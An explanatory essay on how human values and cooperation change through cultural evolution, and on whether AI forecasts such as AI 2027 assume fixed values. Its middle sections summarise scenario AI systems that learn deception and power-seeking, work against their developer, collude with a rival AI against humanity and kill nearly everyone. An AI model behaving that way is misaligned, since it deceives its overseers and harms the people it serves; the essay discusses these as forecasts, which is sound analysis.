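# Can human values and willingness to cooperate evolve, and how might AI affect that?

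## What does it mean to say that human values evolve?

To say that human values evolve is to say that what a population regards as good or important changes over years or centuries. Anthropologists, psychologists, economists and biologists study this change as part of cultural evolution, a field that took its modern form in the 1980s, when a few researchers published mathematical models of how people learn from one another. A related question is whether people's willingness to cooperate also changes. Both questions matter for forecasts about artificial intelligence, because a forecast that reaches decades ahead has to assume something about what people will want and how well they will work together.

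A change in public opinion can have several explanations. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* (Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 18% of Americans in 1936 approved of a married woman working if she had a husband to support her, compared with 86% in 1985. Millions of people may have changed their view of what women are owed. Older Americans who disapproved may have died, and younger ones who had always approved may have taken their place. Or people may have cared about the same things throughout, such as family income, and come to see a wife's job as a good way to get them.

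### Values, preferences and norms

A value is a lasting, general view of what is good or important, which guides many particular choices. Someone who values honesty hands back extra change in a shop, admits a mistake at work and thinks less of a politician who lies. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Schwartz uses this generality to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. His theory of values is the one psychologists use most, according to *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023). It lists ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement, hedonism and benevolence, and holds that people everywhere recognise all ten but rank them differently. So a change in someone's values is usually a change in this ranking, such as security moving up and hedonism moving down.

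A preference is narrower than a value. It is a ranking of particular options, such as tea over coffee or the bus over the car. Preferences depend on values, but also on taste, price, health and habit. A man who switches from beef to lentils may have come to care about animals, or his doctor may have warned him about his heart. Only the new concern for animals would be a change of values, though he buys the same food either way.

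A norm is a shared rule of conduct, such as queueing, that people follow partly because others follow it and expect it of them. Brushing one's teeth in the morning isn't a norm, although nearly everybody does it, because people would go on brushing whatever they expected of others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri is more exact. She holds that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. If they lose either belief, they may stop following the norm. A woman who waits her turn at a bus stop in one city may push forward in another where nobody queues, without changing her opinion of what is fair.

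### Cooperation and two games that measure it

Cooperation is hard to sustain in a social dilemma, where each person gains by not contributing but all do better if everyone contributes. For example, flatmates who share a kitchen all want it clean, but each would rather someone else cleaned it.

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-person version. In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) had 1,079 Norwegians play it and paid a few randomly drawn players their earnings. Two strangers each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each stood to receive 800 kroner, and if both defected, 400. If only one defected, the defector stood to receive 1,200 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore brings a player 400 kroner more whatever the partner does (1,200 against 800, or 400 against nothing). Yet if both players defect for that reason, each gets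 half of what they would have got had both cooperated.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of *n* players starts with some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *r* and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Each dollar contributed therefore returns *r* dollars to the group, of which the contributor gets *r*/*n*. When *r* is between 1 and *n*, the players face a dilemma, because contributing makes the group richer but the contributor poorer.

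Take five players with 1 unit each and a multiplier of 3. A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 3/5, or 0.6, for a net loss of 0.4. Each of the other four gains 0.6 from the same act. Here is what the fifth player ends up with:

| The other four | Fifth player contributes | Fifth player keeps the unit |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Two contribute | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| None contributes | 0.6 | 1.0 |

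In every row, a player earns 0.4 more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. But each player finishes with 3.0 if all five contribute, and only 1.0 if all five keep their units.

Many people contribute anyway, some more reliably than others. A cooperative disposition is a person's readiness to give something up for a benefit that others share, measured across situations because a single act is weak evidence. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) gives the example of a man who carries a traveller's suitcase off a train. He may want to help, arrange a date or steal the suitcase.

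Reigstad and colleagues looked for such a disposition by testing the same Norwegians twice, about four months apart. People who gave nothing in the first round, in either a public goods game or a dictator game (where a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger), cooperated at a rate of about 30% in the second round. Those who had given part of their money cooperated at about 50%, and those who had given all of it at about 60%. People were therefore consistent, but only loosely. The correlation between giving in the dictator game and in the public goods game was 0.22 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and the researchers found no reliable correlation between the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. The team that first named this trait the "cooperative phenotype" had already cautioned that the games are not interchangeable, as McAuliffe et al. (2018) note. A change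 in one game's results is therefore weak evidence that a population has become more or less cooperative.

### How behaviour can change while values stay put

People can start or stop cooperating without any change in what they care about, because their incentives or their beliefs about other people change.

In the public goods game, a player may start contributing because the incentives changed or because her values did. Suppose a player, Ana, counts each unit that goes to someone else as worth a tenth of a unit to herself, a crude measure of how much she values other people's welfare. With five players and a multiplier of 3, contributing one unit costs her 0.4 and gives the others 2.4 in total, which she counts as 0.24, so she keeps her money. If the multiplier rises to 4, contributing costs her 0.2 and gives the others 3.2, which she counts as 0.32, so she contributes, even though she cares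 about the others exactly as much as before. She would also start contributing if the multiplier stayed at 3 and her concern for others doubled to a fifth, because she would then count the 2.4 units as 0.48, more than the 0.4 she loses. An observer who saw only her contributions could not tell whether the incentives or her values had changed.

Punishment is another incentive. Jensen and colleagues report that contributions quickly fall when people play the public goods game over repeated rounds. Contributions can stay high if players can pay to punish one another, but that is little reason to think the punishment option made them kinder.

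A change in people's beliefs about others can also change their behaviour without changing their values. In a 1972 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord in the sample was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A landlord with that belief might turn unmarried couples away for fear of what the neighbours would think. If he learned the true figure, he might stop, even if his own view of marriage stayed the same. People can also infer what others think from public policy, correctly or not. In one experiment reviewed in *Social norm change* (Andrighetto, Gavrilets and colleagues, 2024), Americans who learned that their state had passed a mandate for 100% renewable energy gave higher estimates of support for such a mandate among the state's residents than people who had not been told.

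This is why some norms collapse within a few years. Smoking around other people without asking went from ordinary to rude quite suddenly, though smokers' deepest convictions probably didn't change as fast. A practice that most people privately dislike can also last a long time if each of them thinks the others approve.

### Genetic and cultural evolution

Some of what people want is a product of genetic evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, evolutionary psychologists explain that the taste for fatty food is widespread because it was useful in the distant past, and those who had it left more descendants. In humans, genes pass only from parents to children, so such a change takes many generations to spread.

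Culture travels by other roads. In this field the word covers far more than opera and novels. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* defines it as any information that passes between individuals through social learning rather than through genes, which takes in languages, recipes, technologies, norms and attitudes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) lists values among such traits by name. Cultural evolution is change over time in this learned material, and it has three parts:

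- **Variation:** people differ in what they say, do or believe. Some English speakers once gave the past tense of "to chide" as "chid" and others as "chided", to borrow the Cultural Evolution Society's example.
- **Transmission:** people pick these things up from one another. Children and newcomers heard one form or the other and copied it.
- **Selection:** some variants spread more than others. "Chided" follows the regular pattern and is plausibly easier to remember, and over the past 200 years it has gained ground in print while "chid" has faded.

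The same scheme applies to values. Parents differ in whether they prize obedience or independence more in a child. Children learn which matters more from their parents, teachers, friends and films. If independent people in a given economy earn more and others look up to them, more of the next generation may value independence. Formal models of how norms spread describe how such advantages add up across a population.

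Because people learn from their peers as well as their parents, cultural evolution can act within a single generation. A teenager can take up vegetarianism from a friend in a week. Mesoudi (2024) notes in *Cultural Evolution* that learning among peers produces faster change than learning from parents. People also invent things on purpose, whereas genetic mutations are undirected. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared how fast the dimensions of artefacts, such as arrowheads and pots, and of animal bodies change. Over a thousand years, the typical animal trait changed by about 6% and the typical artefact by about 42%. Over a single year the gap was much smaller, roughly 1.4% against 2.2%. These numbers do not carry over directly to values, which have no physical dimensions to measure, but peer learning and deliberate invention can speed up change in beliefs as they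 do in artefacts.

Not every change in values is cultural evolution in this sense. After the global financial crisis, young Europeans came to care more about security and tradition and less about hedonism, according to research that Steinert summarises. Each of them may have reacted separately to the same bad news. The change becomes cultural evolution to the extent that people then learn the new priorities from one another. Cultural evolution also doesn't always depend on selection. If the few families who founded a remote village happened to be unusually strict, their descendants may be strict too, even if strictness never had any advantage. Change in values that no selection pressure directs or corrects is called cultural drift.

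"Evolve" implies change, not improvement. Early social scientists often confused the two and ranked societies on a ladder from savage to civilised, a mistake that helped put evolutionary ideas out of favour in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century. A value spreads because people find it easy to learn, because they admire those who hold it, or because those who hold it have many children, and none of these reasons makes it good. Mesoudi gives the example of copying prestigious people, which can drive ever more extravagant displays of status, such as enormous mansions, much as sexual selection produced the peacock's tail.

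### Three ways a population's values can shift

The average strength of a value in a population can change because individuals change their minds, because generations replace one another, or because some groups grow while others shrink. If we divide the population into groups, with *s* as each group's share of the total and *v* as the value's average strength within that group, the population's average is the sum of *s* × *v* over all the groups. When individuals change their minds, *v* changes. The other two processes can change the average by altering only *s*.

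**An individual's values can change**, although most people think of their own as fixed. Steinert describes a study that followed Poles who emigrated to Britain and found that their values adapted to the new country. Some changes are temporary, as when Finnish students briefly put more weight on security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Great upheavals do not always change people's values. Researchers found no significant effect five or six years after the fall of communism in Central and Eastern Europe.

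**Cohorts replace one another.** A cohort is the set of people born in the same period. Cohort replacement is change in a population's average view that happens because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. For example, suppose half the adults in a town are old and half are young, and 30% of the old and 70% of the young accept tattooed bank clerks. Overall, 50% accept them. A generation later, the old have died, the young have become the old, and 70% of the new young adults also accept tattooed clerks. The town's figure is now 70%, even though no one has changed their mind. Survey researchers can estimate how much of a real trend comes from cohort replacement.

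**Groups grow or shrink.** Akaliyski and colleagues scored support for gender equality in work, education and politics from 0 to 100 in 78 countries between 1995 and 2022. The average score rose from 52.1 to 62.5 when every country counted equally, but only from 52.7 to 55.2 when countries were weighted by adult population. This is partly because populations grew fastest in countries where support was low. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the adult population, the weighted score would have reached 57.0, an increase about 72% larger than the actual one. That increase is still much smaller than the one with countries counted equally, so support must also have risen less, on average, in the more populous countries.

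In practice, the three processes happen at the same time. Akaliyski and colleagues also found that women with less egalitarian views have more children and have them earlier, so their children join the adult population sooner. Parents tend to pass on their views about gender, partly through upbringing and partly, some studies suggest, through genes. Many people in a country can therefore become more egalitarian while these differences in childbearing push the country's average the other way.

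## Do AI scenarios treat competition and values as fixed?

A scenario is a story about one way the future could go, detailed enough that people can later check it against events. Some AI forecasters like scenarios because writing one forces them to spell out who does what and when. They also have to decide what the people in the story will want, and they often do this without comment.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), including the US vice president. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the US and its Chinese rival DeepCent, from mid-2025 to October 2027, and then splits into two endings. OpenBrain builds AI systems that are good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. China steals one of these systems in February 2027. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest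 system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using it, with DeepCent only two months behind.

### What changes in the story and what doesn't

| | 2026 | September–October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of OpenBrain's progress on algorithms, compared with human researchers alone | 1.5 times | about 50 times |
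| US government's role | buys services from OpenBrain | sits on a committee that helps run OpenBrain |
| American public | 10,000 people protest in Washington | 20% call AI the country's most important problem |
| DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain | about six months | about two months |
| The US and China | racing | racing |

In *AI 2027*, the race between the US and China continues despite several chances to end it. In August 2027, American diplomats sketch an arms control treaty for AI, but their government prefers to extend its lead, and China's overtures fail. The American public dislikes OpenBrain (25% approve and 60% disapprove), so the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance while continuing the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, describes an arms race that leads both countries to cut corners on safety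 and automate the economy despite public objections.

Public opinion changes a good deal in the story, but it is hard to find a change in public values. People turn against AI because they fear for their jobs and safety, which they already cared about before the story began. By July 2027, a tenth of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI "a close friend". That could plausibly change what those people care about, but the story spends only one sentence on it. In the slowdown ending, many people give in to consumerism while others turn to religion or reject consumerism, but this happens only around 2029, after the important decisions have been made.

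Kokotajlo and colleagues describe in some detail how the values of AI systems could evolve, but they give no comparable account of how human values respond to pressure. In their scenario, OpenBrain trains its systems to be honest, but it trains them much harder to succeed at difficult tasks, and its tests can't always distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Training therefore strengthens whatever habits earn high scores. After many rounds, Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gain influence, and it treats honesty as a nuisance. This process is close to the variation and selection described in the previous section.

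In both endings, the rivalry eventually stops because of what the AI systems do, not because people become more cooperative. In the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty and design chips that enforce it. In the race ending, the two systems merge their aims in a single successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival and later kills nearly everyone.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their best guess, not a recommendation. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. Such exercises can show how people with given aims might clash, but they are less useful for learning how aims change, because the players bring their own values.

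AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. It does not cover the possibility that any of the competitors might stop wanting to win the race.

### Buterin's objection: only the leader advances

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario also keeps everyone else's economic and defensive abilities roughly fixed while the leading AI gains almost godlike powers. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's prediction that medicine will have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

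In the race ending, Consensus-1 wipes out humanity by releasing a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities. Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case, so an 18-fold cut would stop a disease in which each case otherwise causes up to 18 more. He thinks that would be enough for every existing airborne disease, even measles.

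He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If software developers have AI tools that are good at finding bugs, they can fix the bugs before attackers exploit them. A person facing a brilliantly persuasive AI could have a slightly less brilliant one on their side to check the first one's claims. These defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing.

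Buterin concedes that many of these measures would be hard to roll out quickly today. His argument also depends on the second-strongest AI being loyal to the people it protects, but in the race ending, DeepCent's system understands what its American counterpart is doing and makes a bargain with it at humanity's expense. A second strong AI offers little protection if all the strong systems would rather deal with each other than with us.

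Still, I think the objection matters for values as well as for defence.

If no AI gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest, competition among many states, companies and AI systems continues after 2030, as does any effect it has on their values. Buterin concludes that a race to beat China becomes more dangerous on this view, because defence fails when one competitor gets far ahead of everyone else.

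### Will values stop responding to competition?

Competition has shaped the values people hold today, since some values helped their holders to survive, prosper and win converts. Advanced AI could end that influence or prolong it. There are three main possibilities:

1. One AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch it. It keeps its original goals throughout and then arranges the future to suit them.
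2. Many AI systems share power, and each learns to build successors with exactly its own values. Whatever mix of values exists at the start becomes permanent.
3. Many AI systems build successors, but the copying of values is imperfect. Values drift, and those that help their holders gain resources spread.

In the first two futures, values "decouple" from competition, meaning competitive pressure no longer affects which values dominate. One critic within the field claims that most alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, assume one of these two futures, often without saying so. The critic gives examples but no survey, so "most" is an impression. The race ending fits the pattern, though, because Consensus-1 inherits its values from two rivals and then faces no competition.

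The case for decoupling starts with a clever agent's ability to postpone what it wants. An agent that loves leisure would normally lose to one that loves work. But if it is patient, it can work just as hard now, gather as many resources, and enjoy its leisure after the competition ends. Its values then don't put it at a disadvantage.

This works only if the agent can ensure, without using any resources, that its successors will still love leisure. Suppose one agent uses 5% of its resources in each generation to check that its successors share its values, while another uses 1%. All else equal, the second agent will have almost eight times as many resources after 50 generations, because (0.99 ÷ 0.95)⁵⁰ is about 7.9. It will have more descendants, though they may want quite different things from their ancestor. But an agent that checks nothing may leave descendants that don't resemble it at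 all, so competition might favour a moderate amount of checking.

A single world power could suppress such competition, though its departments and AI systems might still compete with one another. The critic isn't sure that competition will continue indefinitely but puts the chance above 30%. Even a much lower chance would be a reason to write some scenarios in which values keep changing.

### Scenarios in which people change

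Some scenarios let people's values change. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but representing only its author's views, offers an alternative to the AI 2027 timeline. By September 2027, the author thinks, part of the public may plausibly regard AI systems as people who deserve freedom and rights. Some humans will have AI partners, and some AI systems will claim to be persons. The idea could spread to employees and leaders of AI companies, and the public argument about it would end up in the text that companies use to train the next systems.

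This might not be a change of values. Someone who comes to believe that a chatbot can suffer may be applying an old value, that cruelty is wrong, to a new case. But if people began to rank the interests of machines above things they used to put first, such as national security, their values would have changed.

The same author expects competition to get worse. Several American companies would stay close together, partly because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, but would keep distrusting one another. Talks about international cooperation would collapse "for stupid human reasons". The author also doubts that whole countries suddenly "wake up" to AI, and expects most social attitudes to change gradually.

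*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop it. People's values aren't a main variable. Yet in the "Plateau" scenario, where AI progress stalls, talk of an arms race has largely faded by 2027, and policymakers no longer believe that AI will give the US or China a decisive military edge. The two countries remain on bad terms and their trade war continues, so their beliefs about AI have changed rather than their feelings about each other.

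Trust also collapses in one ending of "Plateau". Hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful, freely available model, and a wave of cyberattacks and disinformation follows. People stop trusting digital news and become constantly vigilant. This could make them less cooperative without changing their values.

The most radical changes in values appear in scenarios where alignment succeeds. Suppose AI systems do what humans want and also give them new ways to change what they want, such as genetic engineering. Each step might seem sensible to the people taking it, yet they could end up with values that nobody at the start would have accepted. A common reply is that a very intelligent, well-aligned AI would foresee this and help people avoid it. That may be right, but somebody would still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

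### Is five years too short for values to matter?

A scenario that ends in 2030 can reasonably treat values as fixed, because values usually change slowly. Between 1936 and 1985, even the large rise in Americans' approval of married women working averaged only about 1.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, a five-year scenario that ignored the change would be wrong by about seven points.

Cohort replacement alone is slower still. Suppose adulthood lasts 60 years and every age group is the same size, so one adult in 60 dies each year and a young adult takes their place. Suppose also that support for some view is 40 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among those they replace, and that nobody changes their mind.

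| Length of scenario | Share of adults replaced | Change in average support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 3 points |
| 14 years | 23% | 9 points |
| 30 years | 50% | 20 points |
| 60 years | 100% | 40 points |

A three-point shift in values would rarely change a scenario's plot, but a twenty-point shift might. A scenario that covers a century has to explain why values would stay the same across generations.

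A short timeline is a weaker reason to treat values as fixed if AI speeds up changes in values. Norms can sometimes shift within a few years even without AI. In the race ending of AI 2027, nearly everyone with access to Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, talks to it for hours every day. It would be surprising if this didn't affect what they cared about. Making AI research fifty times faster needn't make moral change fifty times faster, since people still need time to raise children and make friends, but assuming no acceleration is also a guess.

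A small group can also matter more than the average citizen. The committee that decides whether to keep using Agent-4 votes 6–4 to slow down in the ending where humanity survives, and 6–4 to continue in the ending where it goes extinct. Only two members need to vote differently to change the outcome. Those two might value safety over victory more in one ending than in the other, or they might just interpret the evidence about Agent-4 differently. Either way, the outcome could change even if the wider population's values stayed the same.

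The slow pace of ordinary cultural change also justifies treating values as fixed only for the few years the story covers. In the race ending, the winning AI goes on to spread through space, so the events of those years settle which values will prevail for a vast stretch of time. That conclusion holds only if competition stops shaping values, which the slow pace of cultural change does not show.

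A quick arrival isn't certain either. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. MIRI's author says that nobody involved is more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years. If it takes twenty years, many of those making decisions about it will be people who are now at school.

### Do calls to slow down show that rivalry can change?

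Calls to stop the AI race make sense only if those in it are able to stop, and people do make such calls. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's team was urging the major powers to make a deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the US and China. AI companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

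A government could accept such a deal without caring more about its rival. In a simple model, two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. Each scores 6 if both slow down and 3 if both race. If only one races, it scores 10 and the other scores 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with racing as defection.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that any race has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster, which each scores as 0. They value every outcome exactly as before, but the expected score from racing has halved:

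| The other country | Slow down | Race, if racing is safe | Race, with a 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Races | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

A country now prefers to slow down if it is sure its rival will too, because it gets 6 instead of 5, but it still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. With these numbers, it should slow down only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will do the same. Verification matters because inspectors can raise each side's confidence without making either side kinder.

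The slowdown ending contains almost this situation. By December 2027, China wants a mutual slowdown, and engineers have worked out ways to monitor the chips that run AI. But neither government is convinced the methods will detect cheating, and neither wants to look weak, so they do nothing.

A competitor that wants a pause may be no less competitive than before if it wants one because it is behind. In *AI 2027*, trailing American companies call for regulation to slow OpenBrain once they realise they can't keep up, and China becomes interested in a treaty because it fears losing. In the race ending, China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, partly because he has become frightened of the technology, while OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning.

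The real appeals of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that values have changed. The 2025 statement calls for a ban that could end once development is safe and popular, so someone who badly wants superintelligence could sign it. Kokotajlo's team had already written in 2025 that slowing down was a better choice than racing, and had promised policy recommendations. Their later proposal may show that they have worked out a strategy, but it doesn't show that their values have changed. A leading company or country that made a serious sacrifice to slow down, with no assurance that its rivals would follow, would be stronger evidence, though fear of its own technology could lead to the same decision.

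A successful slowdown would also give values more time to change. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's team published as its preferred scenario, the US and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Rodriguez and Cox. People use the years in between to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Children born in 2022 will be 18 by then, and nearly a quarter of adults will be new if the simple model above is roughly right. The leaders who sign such a deal would be relying on many people who were too young to have a say in it.

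## How much do values change between generations?

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). Most changes in values are slower, and surveys in some countries have found almost none over two decades.

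### What the World Values Survey has found

The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to people around the world since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected up to 2022. These are some of the changes they report:

| Question | Country | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
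| Is obedience an important quality in a child? | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Is divorce justifiable? (0 = never, 1 = always) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (same scale) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Is responsibility an important quality in a child? | Canada | 53% | 47% |
| | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% |

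The figures for Canada and Hong Kong cover about twenty years, from 2000, while those for Australia and Pakistan compare each country's first survey with its latest. Over those twenty years, the average Canadian answer on homosexuality moved by a quarter of the scale's length. The changes don't all run in one direction, as Australians came to care less about obedience in children and Pakistanis came to care more.

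An opinion about divorce concerns only one kind of act. But if a population becomes more tolerant of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and places less importance on obedience in children, its values have probably changed as well as its opinions.

### Inglehart and Welzel's theory

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed such patterns to how secure people are when they grow up. He argued that people who grow up poor or in danger learn to value obedience and loyalty to the group, while those who grow up taking food and safety for granted put more weight on autonomy, self-expression and tolerance.

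Christian Welzel, a former president of the World Values Survey Association, developed the idea further. In *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021), he argues that people with money, schooling and access to information get used to planning their own lives, and then resent being told what to think. He calls the resulting outlook "emancipative values" and measures it with twelve questions, three on each of four themes:

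- **Gender equality:** equal access for women to education, jobs and political leadership.
- **Child autonomy:** a preference for independent and imaginative children over obedient ones.
- **Public voice:** free speech, and a say for ordinary people at work and in politics.
- **Personal choice:** tolerance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce.

The combined score runs from 0 to 1.

Welzel holds that people form their values in youth and mostly keep them, so prosperity changes a country's average values only as people who grew up in prosperity replace people who didn't. A country can therefore be rich for decades while many of its citizens hold values they learned when it was poor. By the same logic, a generation that grew up amid job losses, from automation or anything else, should care more about security.

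Some of the evidence fits. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on culture, describes Welzel's test across 49 nations, in which countries that became richer also developed more emancipative values. But countries with more emancipative values also later became richer, so each seems to influence the other. Welzel had no early surveys for many of these countries and estimated the missing values by extending each country's later trend backwards, which makes the test less convincing.

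A dispute in the *Journal of Democracy* was about whether emancipative values are rising everywhere. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022) compared the first survey since 1990 with the latest in each of 29 countries that Freedom House did not rate as "free" in 1995. The average score rose only from 0.35 to 0.36. Scores rose in 19 countries, fell in eight and stayed the same in two. Colombia gained 0.14, while Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each lost 0.09. Scores did rise in the countries that were already free.

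In *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022) replied with a chart in which scores rise among both autocracies and democracies, but more steeply among democracies. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two sides used different ratings to sort the countries, and the critics' 29 countries include "partly free" ones such as Brazil and India. Both sides agree that established democracies changed the most. For the rest of the world, the evidence seems to support a small average rise at best, with large differences between countries.

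The critics also question the choice of the twelve items. All three questions about equality concern women, although the survey also asks about income, race and religion. Choosing different items might have produced a different trend.

### Are countries becoming more alike?

Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' answers grew further apart on 27 of 40 survey questions. If prosperity pushes every country towards the same values, these differences should eventually shrink as poorer countries catch up. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer in each wave of the survey and measured how widely these averages were spread. Between the first wave and the last, the spread increased by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

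Those are among the most extreme cases. Across all 40 questions, the spread grew by only about 0.004 per wave on a scale from 0 to 1. The seven questions on which answers diverged fastest all concern tolerance or obedience. On these, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more emancipative, while those in Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same.

Values can diverge even between places that are both getting richer, as they did in Canada and Hong Kong. Income per person in each roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Both became more accepting of homosexuality, as Inglehart would have expected, but Canada changed faster, and the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Rising wealth may therefore shift values in a similar direction in some places, but by different amounts. In Europe, richer countries tended to have more distinctive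 values than poorer ones, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa.

The survey also added countries over the years, and a more varied set would produce a wider spread even if nobody's values changed. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries grew further apart after the 1990s, but there was no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence has at least slowed. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength over the seven waves.

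The survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis questioned 1,200 people in Greece in spring 2025, and its report *World Values Survey* (2026) compares their answers with those from 2017. Support for a strong leader whom parliament and elections cannot control rose by 8.7 percentage points to 17.7%, and support for military government rose by the same amount to 14.5%. About nine in ten Greeks still consider democracy a good way to govern, down 7 points from 2017, but only about 83% of those aged 18 to 35 do.

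This is evidence against Welzel's expectation that younger generations will be more committed to democracy. But it comes from one country, and two surveys eight years apart can't distinguish a new generation's lasting values from temporary discontent.

### Ageing, period and cohort

Young and old people may disagree for several reasons. People may change as they age, perhaps becoming more cautious once they have children and a mortgage. Events such as a war or a financial crisis may change everybody at once, which researchers call a period effect. Or each cohort may keep the views it formed while growing up.

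Suppose a country has five equally large cohorts of adults, each covering twelve years of age. Support for some view ranges from 30% in the oldest cohort to 70% in the youngest. Twelve years later, the oldest cohort has died, and a new one has entered adulthood with 80% support:

| Cohort | Support now | Support in twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 30% | no longer alive |
| Second oldest | 40% | 40% |
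| Middle | 50% | 50% |
| Second youngest | 60% | 60% |
| Youngest | 70% | 70% |
| New adults | still children | 80% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **60%** |

The average rises by ten points, although no one has changed their mind. The increase is the share of adults replaced (a fifth) times the gap in support between those who arrive and those who leave (80 minus 30, or 50 points).

If every later cohort also enters at 80%, the average continues to rise, to 68%, 74%, 78% and finally 80%. The country therefore keeps changing for 48 years after its young people stop becoming more favourable than their predecessors.

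The same table also fits an explanation with no cohort effects. Suppose that growing twelve years older makes a person ten points less likely to support the view, while twelve years of changing times make everyone ten points more likely to support it. These two effects cancel out for people who are already adults, so each cohort's support stays the same. New adults are as young as the previous new adults were, so only the changing times affect their support, which starts ten points higher, at 80%.

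It is hard to tell from surveys which of the two stories is right, because any two of age, survey year and year of birth determine the third, as the sociologist Stephen Vaisey points out in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023). Suppose support equals *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × year of birth. Since age − year + year of birth is always zero, we can add any number to *a* and *c*, subtract it from *p*, and get the same predictions, so more data of the same kind won't help.

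Researchers therefore have to make an assumption. Welzel assumes that ageing has little effect on values and treats differences between today's age groups as evidence of how values changed in the past. For example, suppose that in a 2020 survey people born in 1950 score 0.3 on emancipative values and people born in 1985 score 0.5. If ageing has no effect, the older group also scored 0.3 when it was 35, so the score of 35-year-olds rose from 0.3 in 1985 to 0.5 in 2020. But if people become less emancipative between 35 and 70, the older group may also have scored 0.5 in 1985, in which case values didn't change between the generations.

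*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* objects to this method and to an automatic yearly increase that, according to the critics, Welzel also adds. Some of the results do look odd. He estimates that emancipative values rose in Iran during the first decade of its Islamist regime and in Rwanda during the decade of its genocide. The estimates could still be right, since a government can become more repressive while its people become more liberal, but no survey from those years confirms them.

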